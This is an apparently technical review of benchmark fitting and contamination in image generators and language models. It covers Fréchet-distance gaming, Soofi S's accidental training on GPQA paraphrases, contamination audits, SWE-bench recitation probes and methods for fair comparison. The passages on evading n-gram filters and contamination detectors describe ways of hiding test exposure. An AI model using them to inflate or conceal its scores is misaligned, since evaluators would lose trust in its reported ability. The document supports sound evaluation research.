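Developers can produce the same effect by accident. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a second network, the discriminator, which is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. Projected FastGAN uses a discriminator built on a network already trained on ImageNet. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared it with StyleGAN2, an older GAN, at roughly equal FID on portraits, and found that Projected FastGAN produced many more distorted faces. An earlier human preference study had also favoured StyleGAN2, as did the CLIP-based distance. Projected FastGAN probably matched StyleGAN2's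 FID because its pretrained discriminator led the generator to reproduce ImageNet-like details that improve FID.

The researchers still consider FID dependable for monitoring a training run and generally sound for comparing settings of one system, but they warn against relying on it to compare systems with different designs or training methods.

### When people judged the images

*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) compared FID with human judgement on a much larger scale. The researchers generated images with 41 models across four datasets and paid more than 1,000 participants to look at one image at a time and decide whether it was real or fake. From 207,000 responses, they calculated how often people misjudged each model's images, with a higher error rate meaning more realistic images.

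Diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise in many small steps, fooled people most often on three datasets and tied with GANs on the fourth. But GANs often had the better FID. No common metric computed from Inception features correlated strongly with the human results, except on CIFAR10, a collection of small, simple images. When the researchers replaced Inception with DINOv2, a network trained without labels on a large image collection, the Fréchet distance did correlate with the human results.

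The researchers measured variety separately and found that it didn't explain why FID and people disagreed about diffusion models. It might have, because FID can penalise a model that keeps producing similar pictures, while people who see one image at a time can't notice the repetition. The researchers' case against Inception is strong, but their case for DINOv2 is a little weaker. Each dataset had only 8 to 13 models, and they tried nine encoders before recommending one, so some of DINOv2's agreement with people may be luck. DINOv2 was also new in 2023, so developers had had little opportunity to train generators with it.

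### Training on the distance itself

An accurate FID needs tens of thousands of generated images, while a training step can usually adjust the generator through only about a thousand. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, got around this with running averages. At each step, they updated the generated images' mean as

*μ*<sub>new</sub> = 0.999 *μ*<sub>old</sub> + 0.001 *μ*<sub>batch</sub>,

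and did the same for the second moments, from which they recovered the covariance. They computed the distance from these averages but adjusted the generator only through the current batch of 1,024 images. Without the averages, training made FID worse.

pMF-B, a small generator that makes an image in one step, had an FID of 3.31. Further training on FID alone lowered it to 0.81. Real photographs from ImageNet's validation set score 1.68 against the training photographs, so by this measure the generated images were closer to the training set than the validation photographs were.

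Yang and colleagues repeated the measurement with six encoders: Inception, DINOv2, CLIP, ConvNeXt (a newer image classifier), MAE (trained to fill in hidden parts of images) and SigLIP (trained, like CLIP, on images and text). For each encoder, they divided the generated images' distance from the training set by the validation images' distance from it. A ratio of 1 means the generated images are as close to the training set as the real validation images are. They called the average of the six ratios FDr<sup>6</sup>. The table gives FID, three of the ratios and the average for versions of pMF-B trained on different encoders.

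| Further training on | FID | DINOv2 ratio | SigLIP ratio | CLIP ratio | FDr<sup>6</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.31 | 10.13 | 31.03 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 7.52 | 26.02 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 2.11 | 16.92 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
| SigLIP | 7.71 | 4.27 | 3.61 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 4.65 | 6.94 | 9.81 | 4.20 |

Training on Inception cut FID by 76% but the CLIP ratio by only 10%. Training on DINOv2 or SigLIP made FID worse but improved the average. The researchers thought the versions trained on newer encoders showed better object structure than the version with the lowest FID, which still looked better to them than the original.

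FDr<sup>6</sup> also has a weakness, because SigLIP and CLIP, which both learned from images paired with text, together contribute about two thirds of the original generator's total. Training on SigLIP alone therefore cut the average by more than half, even though the ratios for Inception and ConvNeXt got worse.

The researchers also trained JiT, a generator that normally needs 50 steps per image, to work in one. After training on Inception alone, the largest version had a better FID than the 50-step original (0.72 against 1.97) but a worse FDr<sup>6</sup> (10.18 against 7.66). In a stress test, they trained pMF-B with a learning rate 100 times larger than usual and also optimised the Inception Score, which rewards confident and varied class predictions. The generator reached an Inception Score of 660, compared with 232 for real photographs, and an FID of 2.09, which was still better than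 its starting FID. Its FDr<sup>6</sup> rose to 50.66, and its pictures had unnatural colours and obvious flaws.

Seventeen people compared pairs of image grids and cast 2,929 valid votes. They preferred the further-trained generators to the originals in all three families tested. But they preferred real photographs to the best generator, even though its FID of 0.77 was less than half the photographs' 1.68. All the further-trained generators in this study had been trained on SigLIP, Inception and MAE together. The votes therefore show that training on all three can improve pictures, but we don't know what people would think of generators trained on Inception alone.

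### Scores from encoders left out of training

In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) coined the term *Fréchet hacking* for training that keeps improving the chosen distance while image quality or other distances stagnate or get worse. They left pMF-B unchanged and added to all its images a single noise pattern, trained only to lower FID. FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56, though the noise was plainly visible. They also tracked a small JiT model as it trained on Inception features. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, its Inception distance improved by 29.4% while its CLIP distance got 8.5% worse.

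Three of the six encoders in FDr<sup>6</sup> are the ones that Yang and colleagues used for their main training recipe, so Gao and colleagues added an average over the other three: ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP. The average for the training encoders can be calculated from FDr<sup>6</sup> and this new average. BAR-L, in the table below, is a generator from another research group.

| Images | FID | All six encoders | SigLIP, Inception, MAE | ConvNeXt, DINOv2, CLIP |
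|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BAR-L | 1.01 | 3.57 | 3.79 | 3.35 |
| JiT-H, original | 1.97 | 7.66 | 6.25 | 9.07 |
| JiT-H, trained on three encoders | 0.75 | 2.65 | 0.86 | 4.44 |
| JiT-H, trained with AdvFD | 0.72 | 1.80 | 0.67 | 2.93 |

On the encoders used for training, the further-trained JiT-H appears closer to the training set than real photographs are. On the three encoders left out of training, it is more than four times as far from the training set as real photographs are, though still much closer than the original JiT-H. It beats BAR-L on FID and on the six-encoder average but loses to it on the three left-out encoders.

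AdvFD, the method Gao and colleagues propose, adds an encoder that is updated throughout training to make the remaining differences between real and generated images as large as possible, while the generator is trained to reduce them. This improved the scores on the left-out encoders for all six generators tested, but some improved much less than others. For the largest pMF model, the average fell only from 2.69 to 2.50.

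### Choosing an encoder for a fair comparison

An encoder left out of one generator's training may have been used to train a competitor. Researchers still score generators with DINOv2, as in *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) and *GPIC* (2026), but developers also use it in training. *Exploring Representation-Aligned Latent Space for Better Generation* (2025) reports that aligning a generator's internal representation with DINOv2 features lowered FID from 33.0 to 27.5. That drop is useful evidence because FID relies on a different network. A DINOv2-based distance for the same generator would be a fitted metric, and so unfair to a competitor trained without DINOv2. Even the average over ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP would favour the aligned generator.

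A close relative of a training encoder can cause the same problem, as ResNet-50 did in the resampling experiment. Training on SigLIP cut pMF-B's CLIP ratio by 53%, compared with 10% for training on Inception. Some of the larger improvement may come from better pictures, since people liked the generators trained partly on SigLIP, but the CLIP ratio can't distinguish that from improvement due to features that SigLIP and CLIP share. A second encoder therefore gives a fair comparison only if no candidate has been trained with it or a close relative.

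This condition is getting harder to meet as the method spreads. *Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss* (Marshall et al., 2026) applies it to medical images, and *Efficient Fréchet Distributional Decoder Alignment for Latent Generative Models* (2026) extends it to the decoder, the part of a generator that produces the final pixels. *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports an FDr<sup>6</sup> of 1.45, compared with 1.89 for Yang and colleagues' best ImageNet model at the same resolution. Zhang, Shi and colleagues used the same training encoders as Yang and colleagues, so half of the average again comes from encoders that the generator was trained on.

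*RepFlow* (2026) points out this overlap and trains its generator on features from a network that is not among the six scoring encoders. Choosing a checkpoint by its scores can still tune a model to those encoders. In *Align the Pair, Not the Sample* (2026), an evaluation program computes distances for all six encoders every 1,250 training updates. If a developer used those distances to choose a checkpoint, the model would be tuned to all six metrics.

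Evaluators also need to use the same version of an encoder for every candidate, because *GPIC* found that DINOv2 distances change with the network's size and design. Even then, small differences in score mean little. *The FID Lottery* (2026) measures how much FID varies when only the random seeds for training or sampling change, and notes that FID can respond to differences too small to see. If every available encoder is related to one used in training some candidate, a blind comparison by people, like the one Stein and colleagues ran, is the better test of realism, but variety needs a separate check.

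## Why does benchmark fitting go unnoticed, and what can reveal it?

To compare image generators fairly, an evaluator has to know which encoders each developer used in training. Comparing language models' benchmark scores fairly likewise requires knowing what the models were trained on, but few developers publish their training data, and those who do can be mistaken about what it contains. The makers of Soofi S accidentally trained it on test questions and did not notice, even though they tracked its score on the affected benchmark during training.

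### Test questions under a training label

The benchmark paraphrases in Soofi S's annealing data came from a collection called QA-base. Droste and colleagues built it with a program that chose splits by their labels. GPQA's makers publish all the test questions as a single split, which has the default label "train" on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets. QA-base therefore contained paraphrases of GPQA's test questions, in English and in machine-translated German. Some were paraphrases of questions from GPQA-Diamond, the subset on which developers usually report scores.

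Droste and colleagues measured benchmark scores at successive checkpoints during annealing. GPQA-Diamond rose 11.1 points, from 32.3 to 43.4, without a jump when the contaminated data was introduced. The gain looked ordinary because HumanEval rose by 18.3 points over the same period and the science and mathematics part of MMLU by 9.0. The team now says that such slow inflation cannot be distinguished from real improvement in these curves, and that it never regarded the curves as a defence against contamination.

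A sudden jump was unlikely because QA-base was a tiny part of the annealing pool and the team mixed its data evenly, so the model was trained on the GPQA paraphrases a few at a time over the whole stage. GPQA-Diamond also has only 198 questions, so a score near 40% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, which is enough to hide a small step. To find out how much of the 11.1 points came from the paraphrases, the team would have to repeat the annealing without them, and that stage used more than 6 trillion tokens.

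Outsiders discovered the mistake shortly after release by reading the published dataset. The team confirmed it, disclosed it in a revised report in July 2026, and found that the same error had also brought TruthfulQA, BLiMP (a test of grammar) and Inverse Scaling into the dataset. It had not reported scores on these three tests, but named them so that nobody would mistake a high score for ability. If the team had kept its data secret, nobody outside could have found the paraphrases this way.

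Droste and colleagues removed GPQA from their comparison for all models and recomputed the averages. They also withdrew a group of supposedly held-out benchmarks that had included GPQA, and published a corrected version of QA-base. Their program now chooses splits from a list based on each dataset's original publication, which should prevent the same mistake.

None of these corrections involved retraining, so they fix the tables but leave the model unchanged. They also don't address the team's deliberate use of other benchmarks' training splits, so the new averages probably still include fitted metrics. The team now checks its training data for n-gram overlap with its whole evaluation suite, but that check alone would probably have missed the GPQA questions, because they were paraphrased and translated.

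### A lower score on a newer programming test

The same report shows a possible sign of fitting on programming benchmarks. Soofi S has the same architecture as Nemotron 3 Nano, so differences between their scores should come mainly from data and training. The team tested both models on HumanEval and MBPP, which have been public for years, and on LBPP, a newer set of Python problems designed to limit contamination.

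| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | LBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soofi S | 73.8 | 70.2 | 31.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 72.2 | 67.5 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 67.1 | 65.8 | 32.4 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 63.0 | 62.8 | 32.1 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 60.9 | 58.8 | 27.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 60.2 | 66.7 | 22.4 |

Soofi S has the highest score on both older tests, but on LBPP it is 7.1 points behind Nemotron and slightly behind Qwen3.5 and Olmo 3. One would expect this if its training data contained more material like the older tests. The LBPP result also affects the team's claim to the best code average of 16 open base models, because the English average covers only HumanEval and MBPP. On those two, Soofi S averages 72.0 and Nemotron 69.9. With LBPP included, Soofi S would average 58.3 and Nemotron 59.3.

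The pattern doesn't prove fitting, partly because the tests are small. Soofi S is 1.6 points ahead of Nemotron on HumanEval but 7.1 behind on LBPP, a swing of 8.7 points. Each test has about 160 problems. If all four scores were independent, the swing would have a standard error of about 7 points. The true standard error is probably somewhat smaller, because both models answered the same problems.

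LBPP is also much harder, and Nemotron may be better at hard problems. Soofi's developers used a larger share of German training data and a smaller share of instruction data for programming than NVIDIA did, which could plausibly lower a model's scores most on difficult tasks. The German versions of the older tests don't settle the matter either, since Soofi S trails Nemotron on HumanEval, 65.5 to 68.8, but leads on MBPP, 84.2 to 79.9.

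### Searching the training data

Anyone with access to the training data can search it for test questions. An n-gram filter takes little compute and reliably finds exact copies, but it's easy to evade. If it looks for runs of eight shared words, someone can avoid a match in a 60-word question by changing every eighth word, seven in all. The filter would also miss a translation, which shares hardly any words with the original except names and numbers.

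*CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which Yang, Chiang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on rephrased and translated test items. N-gram filters missed these items, and the model matched far larger models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) reports that contamination missed by standard checks also inflated scores on its Greek benchmark.

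Embedding search can find rewordings, but as with the semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's data, the count depends on how broadly researchers define a duplicate and how much of the data they can search. Neither kind of search shows how much the duplicates raised the score. They may not have raised it, as with the copies of GSM8K in Olmo 3's data.

### Testing a model when its data is secret

An evaluator who lacks the training data can look for signs of exposure in the model's answers, for example by writing new items that match the benchmark in style and difficulty. According to Opoku and Banahene, GSM1k is a set of such items for GSM8K. Some model families scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, while others scored about the same.

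New questions can reveal that a model relies on the original ones, even if it learned them through paraphrases or translations. But new questions are expensive to write, and they must closely match the difficulty of the originals, or a lower score caused by harder questions may be mistaken for evidence of contamination. Like the rebuilt ImageNet test, they also don't detect gains from practice with the format. Once published, they can enter the next model's training data.

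An easier check is to reword the existing questions and see whether accuracy falls. Opoku and Banahene describe a reanalysis by Xiao and Cheng (2026) of models that researchers had contaminated on purpose. The gap between accuracy on the original wording and accuracy on paraphrases was 18.7 points larger for models trained on the test set than for a clean model. For models trained only on the official training split, the gap was 1.2 points smaller than the clean model's. Comparing wordings therefore can't detect the kind of tuning that Soofi's developers did deliberately. On HellaSwag, even clean base models did about 21 points worse on the paraphrases, so an evaluator without a clean model for comparison could easily mistake this drop for a sign of contamination.

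Researchers have also proposed more specialised methods.

| Method | Sign of exposure | What the evaluator needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order test | The model finds the published order of the questions more probable than a shuffled order | Token probabilities | Misses questions that the model saw in another order |
| Confidence test (PaCoST) | The model is more confident on the original wording than on a rewording | Token probabilities | Greater confidence may not change any answers |
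| Reference models (ConStat) | The model does better than other models and benchmarks would predict | Reference models and benchmarks | Reference models may be contaminated too |
| Planted markers (DyePack) | The model has learned random markers hidden in the benchmark | Control of the benchmark before release | No help with benchmarks already published |

Opoku and Banahene also cite a survey which found that some tests for whether a text was in a model's pretraining data can be no more accurate than guessing. Other work they cite shows that a developer can evade several published detectors with little effort.

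### An audit that needs only right and wrong answers

CleanScore is Opoku and Banahene's own method. Its estimate uses only whether each answer was right or wrong. Each benchmark question gets two rewrites that keep its facts, numbers and answer. If *Y<sub>O</sub>* is 1 when the model answers the original correctly and 0 otherwise, and *Y*<sub>1</sub> and *Y*<sub>2</sub> are its results on the rewrites, the gap for that question is

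*D* = *Y<sub>O</sub>* − (*Y*<sub>1</sub> + *Y*<sub>2</sub>)/2.

If a model gets the original question and one rewrite right, its gap is 0.5. Δ is the average gap over all the questions, which is the model's advantage on the public wording.

The advantage has two parts, Δ = *τ* + *b*, where *τ* comes from earlier exposure to the question and *b* from rewrites that happen to be harder or easier than the originals. To estimate *b*, Opoku and Banahene made 60 mathematics problems and 40 science questions that had never been public, and had each one rewritten in the same way. A gap on these controls can't come from exposure. The controls may still differ a little from the benchmark, so the method assumes that the two values of *b* lie within a margin *ρ* of each other, set to 2 points in the main analysis.

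Suppose the advantage on a benchmark is between 2 and 10 points and the gap on the controls is between −3 and 5 (invented numbers). The part due to exposure could then be anywhere from 2 − 5 − 2 = −5 to 10 + 3 + 2 = 15 points. The auditor reports an advantage consistent with exposure only if both this wider interval and the original one exclude zero. Here the wider interval includes zero, so she would not report one.

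The researchers audited five open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 200 questions each from GSM8K and ARC-Challenge. Across the ten combinations of model and benchmark, the average advantage on the public wording ranged from −2.5 to +4.5 points, and none met the rule. The interval for this advantage ruled out anything much above five points in four of the ten combinations, but it extended to about 20 points in the two least precise.

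The rule was likely to miss all but very large effects. In simulations with the same numbers of questions, it detected a ten-point advantage in only 5% of the GSM8K audits and 11% of the ARC audits. The first interval alone would have detected the advantage in nearly all of them, but it can't distinguish exposure from a difference in difficulty. The researchers have planned but not yet run a larger audit with 800 benchmark questions and 900 controls.

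They also tried the confidence test on the same questions. It flagged one model, Phi-3-mini, as more confident on the original ARC questions than on the rewrites, though the model's accuracy was practically the same on both. The difference in confidence is no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing ten combinations. Even if the model did recognise the original wording, this hadn't raised its score.

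### How much of a leak survives rewording

To find out what such an audit misses, Opoku and Banahene deliberately leaked questions into models. They mixed 100 of the 200 GSM8K questions, chosen at random and kept in their original wording, into 1,000 fine-tuning examples. They left out the other 100 questions and all the rewrites. The first model they tuned was Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change |
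|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked, original wording | 46.0 | 61.0 | +15.0 |
| Leaked, rewritten | 48.5 | 57.0 | +8.5 |
| Not leaked, original wording | 49.0 | 40.0 | −9.0 |
| Not leaked, rewritten | 51.5 | 42.5 | −9.0 |

Fine-tuning made the model worse at arithmetic in general, so the leak's effect is best measured as the change on the leaked questions minus the change on the others. The leak added 15 − (−9) = 24 points on the original wording and 8.5 − (−9) = 17.5 points on rewrites that the model had never seen. An audit compares only the two wordings, so it would detect only 24 − 17.5 = 6.5 of the 24 points.

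The researchers repeated this with three other small models and trained each of the four with four random seeds. On average, the leak raised scores by 25 points on the original wording and 19 on the rewrites, so the audit missed about 76% of the gain. The 95% interval is wide, from 50% to 113%. For one model, StableLM-2-1.6B, the gains were 18 points on the original wording and 21 on the rewrites. An auditor would have seen a small gap in the wrong direction and found no sign of contamination.

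These models have only 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, and the leak was far more concentrated than most accidental ones, so the hidden share may differ in a large commercial model. But the experiment shows that an audit that finds no contamination is weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated.

An audit of this kind would also have been poorly suited to Soofi S, which had trained on paraphrases of GPQA. In an earlier check on two very small models, training on the original questions increased the advantage on the public wording by 2.0 and 4.3 points, though only the 2.0-point increase was statistically significant. Training on rewrites didn't increase the advantage in either model.

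### A failed experiment and a misleading result

The researchers tried the same experiment on ARC with StableLM, but it failed. Accuracy on the leaked questions fell from 46% to 28%, while accuracy on the others rose from 40% to 44%, so the leak lowered the score by 22 points relative to the other questions. They had decided in advance that they needed a gain of at least 5 points to draw any conclusions about rewording, so they drew none.

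The cause was a mismatch in format. The leaked examples listed the options and ended with a letter, such as "Answer: A". The test instead measured the probability the model assigned to the text of each option after the question, without listing the options. The model had learned to favour whichever option came first in the training example, and chose it for 68% of the leaked questions, though that option was correct only a quarter of the time. Meanwhile, the training loss had fallen from 1.01 to 0.16, which looked like success.

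Their plan also ruled out further ARC studies whatever the outcome. Opoku and Banahene ran another anyway because they thought the earlier experiment's design was at fault, and they say that readers who disagree should discount it. This time each leaked example was a question followed by the text of its correct answer. The leak raised scores by 49 points on the original questions and 51 on the rewrites, so an auditor comparing the two would again have missed it. The rewrites had kept the answer options word for word, so a model that had memorized the answer could pick it out in either version. When the researchers reworded the options too, the leak still raised scores by about 20 points on average over four seeds.

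They also describe an analysis that would have been misleading. In the first GSM8K experiment, the model newly solved 25 of the leaked questions in their original wording, and its accuracy on the rewrites of those 25 rose by 40 points. The same calculation on questions that had never leaked gave a rise of 25 points, based on 12 newly solved questions, so the 40-point rise is not by itself strong evidence that memorising a question helps with rewordings of it.

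Most of the apparent effect came from selection. A model's results on two versions of a question are correlated, so a model that improved on one version also tends to improve on the other, whatever the reason. The remaining difference of 15 points wasn't statistically significant. Selecting the questions on which a model improved is the same mistake as judging a model by its best checkpoint. Opoku and Banahene avoided it in their main results by comparing all 100 leaked questions, chosen at random before training, with all 100 others.

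### Copies of MATH in pretraining

The CleanScore experiments added the leak during fine-tuning, but many real leaks enter during pretraining. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) studies that stage more directly. The researchers pretrained models from scratch with 34, 62, 93, 153 and 344 million parameters. They added the whole MATH test set to the pretraining text 0, 1, 3, 10, 32, 100, 316, 1,000 or 3,162 times, and trained one model for each combination of size and number of copies, 45 in all. One copy is about 1.4 million tokens long, so 3,162 copies come to about 4.4 billion tokens.

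The researchers then rephrased some test problems while keeping the numbers, and changed the numbers in others while keeping the wording. Either change brought scores back down to those of the uncontaminated models. This happened at every model size and every number of copies, from one to thousands.

Rewording exposed the entire gain here, but only about a quarter of the gain in the CleanScore experiments. The most likely explanation is that the models differed in ability. Models with at most 344 million parameters can hardly solve competition problems, so they could gain only by reproducing text. The CleanScore models could already solve many GSM8K problems, and may have connected a reworded problem with an answer they remembered. The difference between pretraining and fine-tuning could also matter.

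If ability is the reason, rewording would work worst on the strongest models, whose scores matter most. Neither study tested this on large models. The MATH experiments also used only one training run for each combination, so individual scores are somewhat uncertain, but a collapse across all of them is unlikely to be chance.

### Asking models to recite the answers

An evaluator can also prompt a model to reproduce test material from memory. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an attempt to do this with SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark. It has 500 problems, each based on a real repair to one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the fault and the code from before the repair, and must write a change that passes tests it can't see.

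OpenAI used GPT-5 to test three other models for contamination: its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For each problem, GPT-5 received the identification number, the description, the original repair and the tests. It then had 15 turns to elicit information about the problem from the other model. After each reply, it could change its instructions and questions or supply the first words of the answer. A separate model rated each reply for signs of contamination. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself, and OpenAI manually reviewed the examples it published.

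All three models reproduced specific material from some of the problems. GPT-5.2, given a problem's number and part of one sentence from its description, named the right file and function and wrote the code the human programmer had added. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word, along with the four lines the repair had changed. Gemini 3 Flash, given only the number of a problem about usernames, produced details of the description and the exact new pattern for valid names.

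These examples are strong evidence that the models had trained on text containing the repairs. The models may have learned the repairs from the projects' own public records, which many developers use for training, without training on the benchmark itself. The source makes little difference to the score, since the repair is the answer either way.

The examples are weaker evidence of how far the scores were inflated. OpenAI published a few cases without counting how many of the 500 problems each model could recite, and a model may recite a fix that it could have worked out anyway. A model that can't recite anything may still be contaminated, because it might have trained on paraphrases or learned a solution without retaining its exact words.

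### Contamination and faulty tests

OpenAI also found that many of the benchmark's tests were faulty. It examined 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that wasn't in the description. One description covered a single fault, but the tests came from a repair that fixed three. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

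The 138 problems were unusually hard, so the 59.4% rate shouldn't be applied to the whole benchmark. But even if all the other tests are sound, about 82 of the 500 problems are faulty. If a model could pass those only by knowing the original repair, it could score at most about 83.6% without that knowledge. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, and the faulty tests may partly explain that slowdown. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations of AI models, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*.

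Faulty tests lower the scores of models that solve a problem correctly. Contamination raises scores, even on these tests, because a model that has memorized the original repair can reproduce the function name they require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 points to its benchmark score. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that this parameter was added to the software around version 4.1. Passing a test that a correct solution should fail is therefore a useful sign of contamination, though a model may occasionally guess the right name.

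If scores fall when a new benchmark replaces an old one, contamination may have inflated the old scores, or the new tests may reject more correct answers. An evaluator who doesn't separate these two problems can misread the comparison. The settings used to run a test can affect scores even more. Droste and colleagues first measured 9.8% for Soofi S on a set of 500 mathematics problems, because their software cut off long solutions before the final answer. With that corrected, the score was 79.4%.

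In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. When it tested Pro for contamination, it had found fewer and milder cases than in Verified, and no model had reproduced a complete fix word for word. But in a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken. A model that scores lower on Pro than on Verified may have lost the benefit of remembered answers, but faulty tests may also have rejected its correct code.

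## How can fitted and unfitted models be compared fairly?

An evaluator can rarely find models that nobody tuned on any of her benchmarks, and an audit that finds no tuning doesn't prove there was none. She usually has to compare models whose developers prepared them differently. For a fair comparison, she needs to record what each developer trained and selected its model on, and work out which scores this affected. She can then choose a remedy for those scores and report fitted and untouched metrics separately.

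### Recording what shaped each model

The record needs an entry for every combination of model and benchmark. Each entry should show whether the developer trained on the test items, the official training split or data in the same format, and whether anyone looked at the score while the model was still changing.

Developers seldom document their training data in full. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Only two reports described the training data fully enough for someone else to rebuild the mix. This count is the least certain in the study, because the two AI models that coded the reports disagreed on a quarter of them.

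Selection on a benchmark is even harder to trace. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) point out in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* that developers run the benchmarks in a release announcement many times beforehand, to track training, compare designs and choose the checkpoint. An evaluator should therefore assume that a developer selected on every benchmark in its release table, except any it says it held out.

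A score needs the label "unknown" when there is no information on whether the model was tuned on the benchmark. Otherwise, a secretive developer's model could look less fitted than one like Soofi S, whose developers disclosed their training splits. On a popular public benchmark, it is safer to treat an unknown score as fitted.

No list of clean benchmarks will work for every model. The Allen Institute for AI used BBH to develop Tülu 3, its open post-training recipe, described in *Tulu 3* (2024), but held BBH out when it developed the base model in *Olmo 3*. The institute held out BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, for Tülu 3 but used it to develop Olmo 3.

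### Three models and three metrics

Suppose an evaluator has three models and three benchmarks of 500 questions each. The developer of A fitted it to metric 1, which also affected metric 2. The developer of C fitted it to metrics 1 and 2. Nobody tuned B on any of them, and no developer's tuning measurably moved metric 3. (All scores for A, B and C are invented.)

| Model | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Metric 3 | Average |
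|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 (fitted) | 66 (indirectly affected) | 58 | 68.0 |
| B | 70 | 62 | 61 | 64.3 |
| C | 82 (fitted) | 74 (fitted) | 57 | 71.0 |

C has the highest average, but its whole lead comes from the two metrics it was fitted to. On metric 3, B is first and C is last.

This doesn't show that B is the best model. If the errors in the two scores are independent, B's 4-point lead over C on metric 3 has a standard error of

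√(0.61 × 0.39/500 + 0.57 × 0.43/500) = 0.031,

or 3.1 points. The 95% interval runs from about −2 to 10, so C could be slightly better. The evaluator would need about 1,200 questions for a gap of this size to be statistically significant.

She can estimate the gap more precisely if she keeps the models' answers to individual questions. Suppose B alone is right on 50 questions, C alone is right on 30, and on the other 420 both are right or both are wrong. Only the 80 questions where one model is right and the other is wrong affect the gap. The gap's standard error falls to √((0.16 − 0.04²)/500), or 1.8 points, and the interval becomes 0.5 to 7.5. With more such questions, the same 4-point gap would be less certain.

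The fitted scores still have some use. If B had scored 84 on metric 1, it would have beaten two models that had the advantage of being fitted to that metric, which would be strong evidence in B's favour. Readers can also compare A and C with each other on metric 1, but C's 2-point lead means little unless their developers fitted them to about the same degree.

### Choosing a remedy

Each remedy answers a slightly different question, so the evaluator should first decide what she wants to know.

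| Remedy | What the result estimates | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the metric for every model | Performance on the remaining tasks, as released | The remaining metrics are few, irrelevant or also affected |
| Write fresh items | Performance as released on new questions of the same kind | The new questions are harder or easier, or some models have practised the format more |
| Use a hidden test | The same, while the questions stay secret | Developers submit repeatedly, or train for a format they know |
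| Give every model common fine-tuning | Performance after equal further training | The practice data doesn't suit the test, or a developer has better data of its own |
| Correct for selection | The chosen model's score without the luck of the choice | Nobody knows how many candidates there were, or the developer also trained for the test |

Dropping a metric takes the least work. The evaluator has to drop it for all the models, since otherwise she would compare averages over different tests. In the example, this leaves only metric 3, which doesn't distinguish between the models.

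Dropping a few benchmarks from a larger set may lose little information. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two numbers per model accounted for most of the differences between models. From five well-chosen benchmarks, they could predict a model's other scores with a median error of about 4 points. That is accurate enough to show roughly where a model stands, but the error is as large as the gap between B and C. The predictions may work partly because developers tune their models for the same benchmarks.

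Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, measured how much is lost by ranking models on a small selection of benchmarks. Using 5,371 developer-reported scores on 148 benchmarks, they ranked the same models from a curated suite of ten benchmarks and from the full pool, then checked both rankings against benchmarks left out of the calculation. In their stricter comparison, the average rank correlation was 0.804 for the curated suite and 0.839 for the full pool, so the extra benchmarks helped modestly. Since the left-out scores also came from developers, some of the improvement could reflect tuning that the benchmarks have in common.

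A large pool overcounts related benchmarks. If the example included a near-copy of metric 1 with the same scores, C's lead over B on the average would grow from 6.7 to 8.0 points without any new evidence. Lin and Lin reduce a benchmark's weight when others have similar descriptions, so two identical entries share a single weight. When they added copies of existing benchmarks, models moved 0.63 places on average under this rule, compared with 1.95 under equal weighting. If a model reports only one of two related benchmarks, that subject would get half the intended weight in the model's score, so Lin and Lin also tested a version that calculates the weights from the benchmarks each model reports.

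An evaluator can keep the metric she cares about by testing models on new problems. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) tuned its prompts and answer-extraction program on Linguini, an earlier set of linguistics puzzles, and then scored models on problems from the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad. It also used those scores to choose which models to submit for human evaluation, so the chosen models' scores are slightly optimistic even though the problems were new.

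Suppose the evaluator in the example writes new questions for metric 1, and A scores 73, B 70 and C 75. B's score is unchanged, which suggests that the new questions are as hard as the old ones. If they are, A and C had each gained about 7 points from the particular questions in the benchmark. Their remaining leads of 3 and 5 points over B could come from ability or from practice with the format. To find out, she could fine-tune all three models on the same practice material. If they then scored 76, 76 and 77, practice would probably explain most of those leads.

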